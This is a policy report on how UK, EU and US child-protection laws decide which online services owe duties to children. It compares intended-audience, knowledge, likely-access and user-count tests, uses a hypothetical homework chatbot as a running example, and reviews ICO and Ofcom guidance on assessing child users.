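# Regulating AI by Who Actually Uses It Rather Than Who It Was Built For

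## Intended audience, knowledge and actual use as grounds for legal duties

Some laws impose duties on a digital service because of who actually uses it, even if its maker intended it for other people. Most of these laws protect children. The best known are the UK Online Safety Act of 2023, the EU Digital Services Act of 2022, and the Children's code, a set of privacy standards from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They matter for artificial intelligence because a chatbot that can answer almost any question has no natural audience. A chatbot built for office workers may still get a good part of its traffic from schools.

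Any law that protects children (usually defined as people under 18) online has to specify which services have duties toward them. Legislators have used four kinds of trigger for these duties. They differ in what fact triggers the duty, who holds the evidence for it and who has to prove it.

| Trigger | The duty applies if | Who holds the evidence | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-audience test | the provider aims the service at children or designs it for them | Anyone can see the design, content and advertising; the provider holds its own plans | The regulator |
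| Knowledge test | the provider knows, or the law treats it as knowing, that a user is a child | The provider | The regulator |
| Likely-access test | children use the service or probably will, whatever the provider intends | The provider holds account data and logs; outsiders can run surveys | In the UK, the provider must assess the matter itself and be able to justify a "no" |
| User-count threshold | the service reaches a set number of actual users | The provider | The regulator, mostly from the provider's own figures |

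### The homework chatbot

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Its terms require users to be 18 or over, and each new user ticks a box to confirm their age. The company advertises to office workers, but schoolchildren use the chatbot every evening for homework.

The homework chatbot is a service built on a model. The model is the trained software that turns a prompt into a reply, and the service is the app or website people use, with its accounts, terms, filters and prices. The same model can be used in a public chatbot, a bank's help desk and a maths tutor for ten-year-olds, each with different users. A model on a developer's server has no child users until somebody builds a service on it. The Children's code applies to services. According to the ICO's *Services covered by this code*, it covers most things that people request and receive online, including free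 services funded by advertising, as long as they process personal data. The homework chatbot easily fits that description.

Under an intended-audience test, the company probably has no duties towards children. The standard example of such a test is in the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. One of the law's two triggers is that the service is "directed to" such children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Now, On the Internet, Will Everyone Know if You're a Child?* lists the factors considered by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law: subject matter, animated characters, music, child celebrities, advertising, and reliable evidence of who the audience actually is. The last factor means that even this test does not depend entirely on intention. But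 a plain text box sold to office workers has few of these features, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that a general-audience service does not become a "mixed audience" one, with duties towards children, just because some children use it. Much of the EU's AI Act similarly relies on a system's "intended purpose", which depends on the maker's plans.

COPPA also applies to an operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. Operators do not have to ask anyone's age, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but they can acquire this knowledge in other ways, such as by learning what grade a user is in at school. A pupil who tells a chatbot that she is in fifth grade and stuck on fractions has supplied this sort of information, but perhaps no employee will ever read it, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the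 company knows what is in its logs. A pupil who pastes in a worksheet without comment has probably told the company nothing definite. Some statutes go further and rely on constructive knowledge, meaning that the law presumes the provider knew because it should have known, as when it suspected a user's age and chose not to inquire. Our company would face more legal risk under such a statute, especially if its traffic drops sharply every school holiday, although that drop would not identify any one child.

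The likely-access test is the clearest example of actual use creating a legal duty. The ICO's guidance on the code, *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, states that a service whose terms exclude under-18s is still in scope if children use it in reality. The number of children has to be "significant", which is a low bar with no fixed figure. The company has to judge for itself whether it meets the test, record that judgement and be able to defend it, so not checking is a poor strategy. The Online Safety Act uses a similar test. According to Reset.Tech Australia's *The Likely To Be Accessed test and the Children's Online Privacy Code* (2025), if a provider skips the assessment or does it badly, Ofcom, the regulator, treats the provider as if the children's duties applied.

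The tick-box does not help the company either. Ticking a box or typing in a birthdate is self-declaration, where the user states an age and nobody checks it. Age assurance means any method that goes further, including age verification, which checks a person's age against trusted data such as a passport, and age estimation, which works out a probable age from things like facial features or online behaviour. 5Rights, a British children's rights charity, also counts self-declaration as age assurance, but this report separates them because the law treats them so differently. Under section 35 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a provider may only conclude that children cannot get in if it uses age verification or estimation and this normally keeps them out. The ICO also does not accept self-declaration as proof that children cannot reach a service.

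A user-count threshold ignores whether any of the users are children. Louisiana used one in a 2024 law against showing targeted advertising to minors, which covers social media platforms with more than 1 million users globally, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. If a chatbot law used the same figure, it would cover the homework chatbot if it had 1.1 million adult users, but not if it had 900,000 users who were all at school. The count is easy to check but a poor proxy for children's exposure. The Louisiana law pairs it with a knowledge test, so the advertising ban protects only users whom the platform actually knows to be under 18. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users serves a different purpose, to single out services large enough to carry extra duties.

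### From the American law of 1998 to section 123

The likely-access test came out of dissatisfaction with COPPA, some of it as old as the law itself. Edward Markey, then a Massachusetts congressman, wrote a bill that defined a child as anyone under 16. *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2022) recounts that e-commerce companies did not want to lose teenage customers. Civil liberties groups sided with them, fearing that a parental consent rule would cut teenagers off from information about birth control and abortion, or from help in abusive homes. Congress settled on under 13. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," Markey told Jargon. Most websites then avoided having to contact parents by announcing that users had to be at least 13.

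Nearly twenty years later, the British government's Data Protection Bill also set 13 as the age at which a child could consent to an online service's use of their personal data. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords and the founder of 5Rights, objected. Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL] Debate* (2017) records her telling the House on 10 October 2017 that Britain was simply copying COPPA, which the people who wrote it had once described to her as a "terrible compromise". She cited Ofcom figures showing that 21% of ten-year-olds, 43% of eleven-year-olds and half of twelve-year-olds in the UK had a social media profile in 2016, despite terms of service that set the minimum age at 13. Kidron wanted minimum design standards wherever children spent time online, including "those places that they are not supposed to be".

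Under her first attempt at a clause, consent from a child, or from a parent on the child's behalf, would be lawful only if the service met minimum standards of age-appropriate design. The minister, Lord Ashton, rejected this in committee on 6 November, as Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017) shows. One of his reasons came from the Information Commissioner: many services process children's data on a basis other than consent, such as a contract, and the clause would not have covered them.

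Five weeks later, the government and Kidron had agreed on different wording. The new clause ordered a code of practice for services "likely to be accessed by children", and Kidron told the Lords on 11 December that it applied whether or not anybody had asked for consent (Hansard, 2017). The phrase is usually read as an answer to services that say they are not meant for children, but it also closed the consent loophole. Baroness Harding, a Conservative and former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, and Lord Stevenson, for Labour, had signed the amendments. Kidron also credited the children's charities, led by the NSPCC, and two specialists in children's online lives, John Carr and Sonia Livingstone. Sky and TalkTalk had lent industry support.

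The scope of the wording was not obvious to everyone. In the same debate, Baroness Howe asked whether the code would apply only to sites "whose primary intention is to reach children". She gave the example of gambling sites with cartoon characters, which children could plainly use in practice despite being barred in theory. In *Children's Commissioner Anne Longfield's statement on amendment to the Data Protection Bill*, the Commissioner for England welcomed the amendment as the basis of a code for services "specifically designed for children", which is an intended-audience test. The UK government, announcing the clause, described standards for children under 16. In January 2018, Howe asked for a definition that covered everyone under 18, and Kidron, according to Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2018), replied that she already understood it that way.

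The clause became section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which does not define "likely" or "children". The ICO's code defines children as people under 18 and interprets "likely" as more probable than not. It applies even to services not aimed at children. The ICO said the wording was chosen because child-protection regimes in other countries had covered only services designed for children, which left a gap. It did not name the countries, but the law firm Reed Smith explicitly draws the contrast with COPPA.

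### The argument over the test

The basic argument for the likely-access test is that a service can put children at risk even if it wasn't designed for them. It may collect a twelve-year-old's location, for example, and a service built for adults may well have fewer safeguards. In a response to an Ofcom consultation, the charity 5Rights wrote, "Children must be protected wherever they are in practice." It relies on an estimate that one in three internet users worldwide is a child. That is a good reason to have some rule for services with mixed audiences, but a worldwide average doesn't show how many children use any particular service.

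Supporters also argue that a knowledge test gives companies an incentive not to ask how old their users are. Reset.Tech Australia, a policy research group, describes how a company can set a minimum age of 13, inquire no further, and deny knowingly processing the data of anyone younger, even while its advertising materials suggest that it can reach them. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes popular services that call themselves "not directed" at children and never ask users' ages, a tactic that lawyers say helps them sidestep COPPA. Neither source counts how many companies do this, but the incentive follows from the rule itself, and the Ofcom figures that Kidron cited suggest that stated age limits did not keep children out. A likely-access test removes most of that incentive, since surveys and the company's own sales pitch can count as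 evidence.

There are also serious objections to a test based on probable users. A provider can check its own marketing plan, but it is much harder to tell whether its probable users include a significant number of 17-year-olds because, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, a 17-year-old's use of the internet is closer to an adult's than to a 12-year-old's. The test is also very broad. Ashton warned in November 2017 that Kidron's first amendments would cover everything from media players to shopping sites, and the final version was still broad. In the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), from DCMS, the department responsible for the code, the ICO accepts that the code covers many news sites because children often read the news, but adds that news is not a core concern. The ICO's remedy is to apply the standards in proportion to risk, which reduces the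 burden on newspapers but leaves them to judge how much of the code they have to follow.

Ashton also worried that children might lie about their age, hide their location, or move to obscure foreign sites that ignore British rules. Kidron answered that about a third of the world's nearly 3 billion internet users were under 18 and that companies would hardly abandon so large a group. This is a fair reply to the fear that services will shut children out, but it does not really address the worry that children will go elsewhere.

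The most durable objection concerns age checks. If a company owes duties to children and cannot tell which users are children, it will be tempted to check everybody. The Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard* argues against widening COPPA on these grounds, saying that legal uncertainty would push companies towards whatever data collection and age checks seemed least likely to bring enforcement action, reducing everyone's privacy. People on the other side saw the problem too. Kidron asked in October 2017 how anyone could verify a child's age without collecting more data from children than from adults, and the next month she predicted a "gold rush toward smart age verification". Livingstone (2023), in *How can we make the internet safe for children in practice*, asked whether society wants companies to assess the age of all their users, or whether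 the risk to privacy and free expression is too great.

Under the Children's code, a service does not need to establish users' ages if it gives everyone the protections meant for children, as the DCMS memorandum explains. If the homework chatbot took this option, office workers would also get child-level privacy settings by default.

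## The UK Children's code and its "significant number of children"

The Children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, contains 15 standards for online services that handle children's personal data. For example, services should switch location tracking and profiling off by default and avoid "nudge techniques", design tricks that get children to hand over more data than necessary. The official business guide *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* lists all 15, starting with the best interests of the child, which providers should treat as a primary consideration when designing a service. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt before the ICO began to take it into account.

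The ICO's *Age appropriate design code* explains how existing data protection law, mainly the UK GDPR (Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation), applies to children. It is "not a new law," the Information Commissioner wrote in the foreword. Woods (2019) explained in *Age-appropriate design* that section 127 of the Data Protection Act requires the Commissioner to take the code into account when deciding whether an online service has met its data protection obligations. A company that ignores the code's standards can still argue that it treats children's data fairly, but it will probably find this harder to demonstrate, according to the ICO's *Using children's information*. If it fails, it faces the ordinary penalties of data protection law, including fines.

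The code applies broadly to online services, with some exceptions. It doesn't cover a public authority's online service if that kind of service isn't normally offered commercially. It also excludes scheduled broadcasts, ordinary phone calls, and websites that only describe a shop or take bookings for in-person appointments. Section 123 also leaves out preventive and counselling services. The ICO applies this exception to websites that specifically offer counselling to children, but not to general wellbeing apps, which have to follow the code. A general-purpose chatbot that teenagers consult about their worries would presumably have to follow it too. The code applies to foreign companies if they offer a service to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there.

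### New services and existing ones

If a service was not designed for children, how its provider judges whether children are likely to use it depends on whether the service already has users.

A new service has no users to count, so its provider considers whether the service's nature, content and presentation would make children want to use it. The provider also considers how people will access the service and whether anything will stop children from doing so. The ICO recommends a "common sense approach" to this assessment.

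Once a service is running, the provider asks whether children form a "substantive and identifiable user group". The ICO says a group can be "identifiable" without anyone finding out which users are children. It's enough that a provider could reasonably conclude that under-18s make up a material group. If the provider concludes that they don't, but evidence later emerges that a significant number of children use the service, it must either follow the code or tighten its access restrictions.

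The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. This does little to settle whether the code applies to a large service, because a million users almost certainly include at least one child. In practice, the answer depends on how many children make a "substantive" group or a "significant" number, and the code used both words without defining either.

### Adult-only services

The original text of the code seemed to exempt adult services. It said that a provider that did not want children on its service should concentrate on preventing access, "in which case this code does not apply". The ICO was trying to avoid perversely requiring restricted services to become child-friendly, but a provider could easily take the passage to mean that an over-18s label was enough.

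In September 2022 the ICO announced that adult-only services are in scope if a significant number of children are likely to use them. The ICO's *Likely to be accessed Impact assessment* (2023) calls this both a revision of its position and a clarification. For a site that had relied on its adult-only label, the effect was much the same as a new rule.

The ICO justified the change with research suggesting that children were using adult services in large numbers. It estimated that at least 3 million children in the UK had seen pornography online, that at least 213,200 used dating sites or apps, and that up to 2.5 million might be playing online games rated 18+. These figures vary a lot in quality. The dating figure is the number of 15- to 17-year-olds on Tinder in Ofcom's data, or 9.3% of that age group, so it counts users of an actual service. For games, the ICO took the 6.7 million children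 who play anything online and multiplied by 37%, the 18+ share of sales among the year's 20 best-selling games. This assumes that children who play online, even four-year-olds, are as likely as adults to play 18+ games, and the ICO presents the result only as an upper limit.

The pornography estimate may be too high, even though the ICO calls it conservative. The ICO reports that half of the children *who had seen pornography* had seen it by the age of 13, but its calculation applies that 50% to every 13- and 14-year-old in the country. Still, the Tinder figure alone shows that an age limit in the terms of service does not keep teenagers out.

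The announcement did not say what number would count as significant. Some organisations kept telling the ICO that the code did not apply to them because they did not have a "significant number" of child users, and pointed out that nobody had defined the phrase. The ICO feared that this would undermine the code. Parliament was also taking longer than expected to pass the Online Safety Bill, which had its own version of the likely-access test. In 2023 the ICO published guidance on how to decide whether the code applies.

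### How few children are enough

Under the ICO's guidance, a number of children is significant if it is more than "de minimis", a legal term for too small to matter. The number doesn't have to be large, and children don't have to be a substantial proportion of users. A test based on a substantial proportion would exempt the biggest services most easily, even though half a percent of 40 million users is 200,000 children.

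A provider can assess the number of child users as a total, as a share of the service's UK users, or as a share of all children in the UK (13.8 million in 2021). It also has to consider what the service does with children's data, because the threshold falls as the risk rises. The ICO gave two examples in its reply to a consultation on the draft guidance. Children may be only a small percentage of the users of a large social media site that profiles users for marketing, but that can still be many children facing a high risk. A new small business may have only a few child users, but if it tracks their location and makes it public, those few are significant "in relation to the risk".

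This is sensible, since nobody needs a detailed inquiry into who reads a harmless website. But it mixes the question of whether a rule applies with the question of how much it requires, which most laws keep separate. A provider has to assess the risk to children before it can tell whether it is in scope, yet assessing that risk is itself one of the code's 15 standards. The ICO addresses this by having providers assess the risk and determine whether they are in scope at the same time, as part of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the UK GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

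### Evidence a provider should consider

The ICO's list of factors falls into two groups. The first is evidence the provider already has. This includes whether anything effective stops children getting in, how many users are children, and any research on how existing users behave. It also includes advertising data, such as whether a lot of users click on adverts for children's products, and complaints about under-age users from parents, children or anyone else.

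The second group consists of indirect signs. Cartoons, game-like rewards and celebrities popular with children suggest that a service will appeal to them, as does children's use of similar services. The provider should also look at outside research, judging how reliable it is, and at its own marketing and business model. Its management accounts or annual report may show that it regards children as part of its audience.

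The ICO does not weight these factors, and the list is not exhaustive. Several consultation respondents asked whether a single factor could bring a service into scope. The ICO answered that it could in some circumstances, depending on the risks, the type of service and its design. I think direct evidence should count for more when the two groups conflict, at least as the worked cases apply the list, because a service can have cartoons but no child users.

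### The hypothetical cases

The ICO illustrated the test with examples of invented companies. It warned that the figures in these examples are not benchmarks, but they are the closest it has come to publishing numbers for the test.

In one case, a dating site has about two million active UK users a month. Its terms require users to be at least 18, and they must declare their age when they register. The provider looks at how many under-age users' accounts it has deleted and how many children it has turned away at registration. It also has market research showing that more than 50,000 monthly users, or about 2.5% of the total, are aged 15 to 17. Most users are young adults, which research suggests is part of the attraction for teenagers. The provider concludes that the number of children is significant and, because a dating site is unsuitable for them, introduces robust age assurance to keep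 them out.

Another dating site is for people over 50. It has around 200,000 monthly users, of whom probably fewer than 20 are children, or at most one in 10,000. It deletes children's accounts immediately. It advertises pensions and life insurance, and research indicates that children prefer dating sites whose users are 18 to 25. The provider decides that the site is out of scope, and keeps the decision under review. A child on a dating site with much older adults could be in serious danger, so the case also suggests that high risk does not lower the threshold to a handful of children.

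The social network in the guidance has over 300,000 monthly UK users and an age limit of 18. It has no children according to the ages users select, but its own software flags 1 to 3% of logged-in users as under-age. If everyone logged in, that would be roughly 3,000 to 9,000 people, before correcting for the software's mistakes. The service also features cartoon videos and live streams of games popular with children. The provider accepts that the code applies, opens parts of the service to users aged 13 and over, applies the code to everyone in those parts, and puts the riskier functions behind an age check.

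In one ICO example, a sewing website has no figures on how many children use it. The site is mostly popular with adults, but children studying sewing at school may use it too. Its operator decides to do nothing more because the privacy settings are already high by default and the site's use of data poses no high risk to children. The ICO does not explicitly say whether the number of children is significant, but the answer would make no difference for this site.

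No numerical example falls between the over-50s site, at 0.01%, and the social network's lower figure of 1%, which is a hundred times higher. The example of a pornography site with 12 million monthly users does not fill this gap, because its provider answers "yes" based on the site's popularity, outside research and the lack of any barrier, without estimating how many users are children. Another pornography service is out of scope because the 8,000 children who reach its age check get no further.

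None of the cases involves a chatbot. The homework chatbot resembles the social network because its tick-box records no children, and the sewing site because children use it for school. If it stores what they type and uses it for profiling, the risk is much higher than on the sewing site. Its provider would struggle to defend a "no".

### The dispute over a numerical threshold

Before issuing the guidance, the ICO compared four options: do nothing, set a number or percentage, publish a list of factors, or rewrite the relevant part of the code. It scored each for strategic fit, cost, achievability, risk and impact, relying partly on its assessors' professional judgement. Doing nothing came last. Rewriting the code would have had the greatest impact, but the ICO did not think it could do this before 2024, because a data protection bill then in Parliament might change the law the code was based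 on. The list of factors was a compromise it could publish quickly.

The ICO rejected a numerical threshold as inflexible because services differ in size, share of child users and use of data, and one figure cannot reflect all three. It added that other regulators often use open lists of criteria, and that existing numerical thresholds tend to come from case law and to be rebuttable. This is a good argument against a rigid cut-off, but the ICO had defined the option as a figure "applicable in all circumstances", the version easiest to reject. It did not separately score a rebuttable presumption, under which a service with, say, 1% child users would be in scope unless it could show otherwise. That would have given companies a starting point and left room to consider risk.

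The consultation drew only 27 responses, two thirds of them from industry, and 59% of respondents disagreed that the definition of a "significant number" was helpful. Respondents called it subjective, and many wanted a percentage or a baseline. They worried that a company could reach a different conclusion from the ICO in good faith and then face enforcement action. They viewed the rest of the guidance more favourably, and 56% found the list of factors useful.

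The most detailed objection came from CIPL (2023), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and more than 85 member companies. CIPL found "more than de minimis" clear, but it was confused by the draft's three ways to measure the number, because the draft didn't indicate whether a provider had to apply all of them. It also noted that the draft case studies seemed to switch between them. The final guidance joins the three with "or", which suggests any one could be enough.

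CIPL also thought that working through every factor would be a disproportionate burden for services whose content clearly doesn't interest children, such as its own website. It asked the ICO to exempt "essential" services such as banks, healthcare and travel, and asked how a company with no direct relationship to end users could count the children among them. It added that children may visit a site in a sudden burst after a social media post, or only at weekends and in school holidays, which a monthly average could hide.

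The ICO made some concessions. It added examples of low-risk services that need to do little or nothing, and explained that the factors are there to help and that effort should match the risk. It refused to exempt small firms, because the risk to a child depends on what a company does with data, not on how many people it employs. On enforcement, it said it would consider a company's efforts to apply the guidance, and would reserve its powers for the most harmful cases or for repeated or wilful failures. That should reassure a company that has kept proper records, though the company still has no figure for what counts as a "significant number" of children.

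The ICO estimated that getting to know the guidance would cost about £34 per organisation, based on one manager spending an hour and twelve minutes reading 5,422 words. This figure leaves out the assessment itself, any age checks and any redesign, which are the costs industry was complaining about. The ICO acknowledged those costs but lacked the data to estimate them, and it could not say with confidence how many services the code covers. Its conclusion that the benefits probably outweigh the costs may well be right, but it rests on a judgement, rather than a calculation, that even a small reduction in harm to children is worth a great deal.

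### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

For its first few years, the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" determined who should follow the Children's code. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the same phrase to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their services from the design stage. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law*, Beeban Kidron, who campaigned for the original clause in 2017, also secured this amendment.

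Since 5 February 2026, a provider whose service children are likely to access must take account of the "children's higher protection matters" when it chooses its technical and organisational measures. This means considering how best to protect and support children who use the service, that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, and that they have different needs at different ages. This duty is weaker than a duty to achieve a particular result, but it is binding law, whereas the code's standards are guidance on how to comply with the law.

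The ICO's *Data protection by design and by default* says that the new duty covers the same services as the Children's code, and that a provider already conforming to the code will probably satisfy it. The Act does not define "likely" or mention a "significant number of children". A court applying Article 25 would interpret the statute's wording, and could in principle set the threshold higher or lower than the ICO has.

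The Act also changed the procedure for statutory codes. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) explains that all of the regulator's statutory codes now have the same legal effect: they are admissible as evidence, and courts and tribunals must take them into account where relevant. Before the regulator amends a code, a panel of experts must consider the draft, and the regulator must publish an impact assessment. Changing the Children's code is therefore a more formal process than before, but the definition of "significant" is in the 2023 guidance rather than the code, so the regulator can revise it with fewer formal steps. The ICO updated its wider guidance on children's data in May 2026 without a consultation, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*.

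Under that update, even providers who believe they are out of scope should give some thought to children. The ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children's personal information?* tells organisations designing a product only for adults to consider whether children are "able or likely" to use it. "Able" is much wider than "likely", but here it is only a design-stage consideration and does not extend the code. A new body, the Information Commission, took over these responsibilities from the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

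## The Online Safety Act: evidence about who actually uses a service

The Children's code covers how a service handles children's personal data, while the Online Safety Act covers what children might see or read there, such as pornography, bullying, or content about suicide and eating disorders. Both use the phrase "likely to be accessed by children", but sections 35 to 37 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* set out a procedure for applying it, with a written record and a default result for providers who skip the procedure.

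Providers of user-to-user services and search services must carry out a "children's access assessment" for each service they run. On a user-to-user service, such as a social network, users can come across content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. A search service is, or includes, a search engine. Providers had to finish the first assessment of existing services by 16 April 2025, and they have three months to assess a newer service from the day people in the UK can use it, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024). An assessment under the Children's code does not count, but providers can reuse the evidence from it, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessments Guidance*.

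### Stage 1: whether children can get in

In stage 1, a provider assesses whether children can access its service. Under section 35(2), it may conclude that they cannot only if it verifies or estimates users' ages and, as a result, children are not "normally able" to get in. The Act does not specify how good these checks have to be at this stage. Ofcom decided that they must be "highly effective", and its *Children's access assessment tool*, an online questionnaire for providers, lists four criteria. The checks must identify children correctly in laboratory tests, keep working in real conditions (including against workarounds that children can easily use), give reproducible results from trustworthy evidence, and avoid discriminating between groups of users. Matching a face to photo ID, estimating age from a face and checking a credit card can all qualify, but self-declaration, debit cards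 and a clause in the terms of service cannot. The provider must also block anyone the check has not identified as an adult.

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation questioned this standard, according to Ofcom's *Statement* of January 2025. Northeastern University London suggested that there might be other ways to be sure that children normally stay out, and the Online Dating and Discovery Association wanted an approach based on risk. Ofcom replied that the wording of the Act ruled out both. It had considered accepting weaker checks, but a provider using one would then wrongly conclude that it had no duties to children, and do nothing to protect those who got through. Yoti, which sells age checks, wanted clearer guidance on quantifying "normally". Ofcom accepted that some children would get past even a highly effective check, but its guidance on access assessments does not give a permitted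 failure rate.

Some of the social networks that children use most infer a user's age from their behaviour on the platform. Ofcom left this method off its list of age checks that can be highly effective, and told Parliament in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that some of these systems may have missed large numbers of children. A chatbot provider that guessed ages from what people type would probably need reliable evidence that its method was highly effective before it could conclude that children cannot normally access its service.

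### Stage 2: counting children or predicting them

If children can access a service, its provider must determine whether the service meets the "child user condition". It does if a significant number of children actually use it, or if it is "of a kind likely to attract" a significant number of them.

Section 35(4)(b) requires the headcount to rest on "evidence about who actually uses a service", not on who its "intended users" are. Parliament put this principle in the statute, whereas the ICO reached a similar position only through guidance. Ofcom explains that people do not need an account to count as users, and that someone who only reads other people's posts on a user-to-user service is also a user. The Act counts everyone under 18 in the UK as a child, so a service with many 16-year-olds can meet the condition even if its provider is certain that it has no ten-year-olds.

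The Act does not define "significant", except to say that it includes a number that is significant in proportion to the service's UK users. Ofcom takes it to mean a number or proportion that is "material in the nature and context" of the service, and says that even a relatively small one could be enough. The Act's use of "includes" leaves room for absolute numbers as well, although Google objected that the Act defines "significant" as a proportion of UK users. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, made a stronger objection that Ofcom's approach went against the ordinary meaning of the word. Ofcom still declined to set a figure because it saw no robust basis for one and feared that services posing a very serious risk to children would use a figure to conclude that they were out of scope.

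It is also unclear whether risk affects how many child users count as significant. The ICO lowers its threshold as the danger to children rises. Ofcom tells providers in a footnote to its guidance that risk "is not a consideration at this stage", and it rejected a request from a group of mid-sized platforms to let low-risk services rule themselves out. But Ofcom warns in its shorter guide, updated in June 2026, that a fairly small number of child users may still count as significant "in terms of the risk of harm". The Scottish Government noticed the ambiguity during the consultation, because it had understood the Act to require counting users first and weighing risks afterwards. Ofcom may mean that high risk can bring a service into scope but low risk cannot take it out.

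A provider can make the prediction without counting children. Section 35(4)(b) covers only the headcount, so for the prediction the provider can consider whether the service benefits children, whether its content and design appeal to them, and whether they are part of its commercial strategy. Evidence of actual use, such as complaints about under-age accounts, still helps. Because counting children is difficult without age checks, Ofcom suggests that providers may prefer to start with the prediction, which for many will be the quickest way to reach a "yes".

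A hypothetical dating site in the guidance takes this route. Its terms exclude under-18s, users declare their ages, and the provider is at first confident that children are unlikely to access it. The provider then considers research on why teenagers find dating sites appealing, news reports of children on similar services, the site's profile and messaging features, and the complaints it has received. Unlike the provider in the ICO's dating example, it answers "yes" without estimating how many of its users are children.

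Section 35(4)(b) may therefore matter in fewer cases than its wording suggests. A provider can answer "yes" based on its service's features alone. It needs evidence about its actual users mainly to answer "no", and it must also show that its service is not of a kind likely to attract children.

Ofcom gives three examples of services that can answer "no" without checking ages: a forum about retirement plans with 5,000 monthly UK users, a forum for people over 40 that mostly discusses travel, and a site about local sport for older people in London. All three have narrow content aimed at older adults. Few teenagers want to read about pensions, and the retirement forum has never received a complaint about a child or deleted a child's account. That record alone would be weak evidence, because a child can read a forum without giving anyone a reason to complain.

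The sports site is a harder case because it has some features that children like to use. Ofcom's questionnaire tells providers to answer "yes" if a service's features appeal to children. If the sports site's provider followed that instruction literally, it would end the assessment before considering the evidence in its favour.

The homework chatbot is very different from these three services. It can produce almost any type of content, and Ofcom considers that a service with a wide range of content is usually more likely to appeal to children. Ofcom also lists homework help as content that attracts them. Children tend to adopt new technology early, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that a larger share of children than adults use chatbots. If the Act covers the homework chatbot at all, its provider would find it very hard to justify a "no".

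### Why "no" is harder to reach than "yes"

The rules on evidence make it easier to conclude that children use a service than that they don't. If thousands of users say they are 15 when they sign up, Ofcom accepts that they are probably telling the truth, and the provider can use this as evidence that children are present. But a provider cannot conclude that children are absent just because no one says this, which Ofcom explains by noting that the Act does not treat self-declaration as age assurance. Children who want to get past an age limit also have a motive to lie, while few adults have any motive to claim to be 15. The homework chatbot's tick-box cannot show that children use it, because anyone who admits to being under 18 does not get an account.

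Ofcom also warns against relying on other incomplete data. A provider should not rely on debit-card payments, since a cardholder may be under 18. It should not rely only on traffic from phones if people also use the service on computers, or only on registered accounts if people can use it without one.

A provider that answers "yes" only has to record the outcome and the date. It does not need to gather evidence, and Ofcom wants it to spend its time on the next step, a children's risk assessment. A provider that answers "no" at stage 2 must record its method and evidence for both the headcount and the prediction.

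If a provider does not carry out its first assessment, section 37 automatically treats the service as likely to be accessed by children from the date the assessment was due until the provider completes it. A poor assessment does not have the same automatic effect, but it breaches the Act's requirement that assessments be "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom can investigate and then decide that the service counts as likely to be accessed by children, even if the provider concluded otherwise. It can also impose a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

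The duty to reassess falls only on providers that have answered "no". They have to repeat the assessment at least once a year, and section 36 requires them to do it sooner in three situations:

- before they make a significant change to a relevant part of the service's design or operation, such as lowering the minimum age or adding a new type of content
- when evidence emerges that their age checks have become less effective
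- when evidence emerges of a significant increase in the number of children using the service.

Ofcom interprets the last trigger broadly. It tells providers to reassess if they become aware of any increase in child users, because the increase might be significant. Growth in total UK users may also indicate more children, unless the service has highly effective age checks that keep them out.

There is a good argument for making "no" harder to justify than "yes". The provider knows much more about its users than Ofcom does, and a mistaken "no" leaves children unprotected, whereas a mistaken "yes" mainly wastes the provider's time and money. Google and the Advertising Association warned that the cost would fall on too many services. Ofcom also asks providers to prove something it admits is difficult to establish without highly effective age checks. A service with broad content can't point to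 its subject matter as a retirement forum can, so it will usually have to check ages or accept the children's duties. Ofcom seems comfortable with this result, and repeated in its July 2026 report that it expects most user-to-user and search services without highly effective age checks to count as likely to be accessed by children.

The weak point is that a badly reasoned "no" could go unnoticed for some time. The provider keeps the record of its assessment and hands it over if Ofcom requires it. In the consultation, the NSPCC asked how Ofcom would identify and prioritise borderline services that had answered "no", and the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners asked whether Ofcom would review such assessments and correct wrong assumptions. Ofcom replied that it may take enforcement action if it suspects that a provider has not done a proper assessment, but it did not promise to check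 assessments routinely.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Sections 35 to 37 apply only to user-to-user and search services, so a chatbot's provider has to look at what the chatbot does before considering who uses it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) sets out the categories.

| What the chatbot does | How the Act classifies it | Must the provider assess whether children are likely to use it? |
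|---|---|---|
| Lets users share content with other users | User-to-user service | Yes |
| Searches more than one website or database | Search service | Yes |
| Publishes pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography service | No, but it must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from that content |
| None of these | Outside the Act | No |

A chatbot that belongs to a larger regulated service, such as a social network, also falls under the Act.

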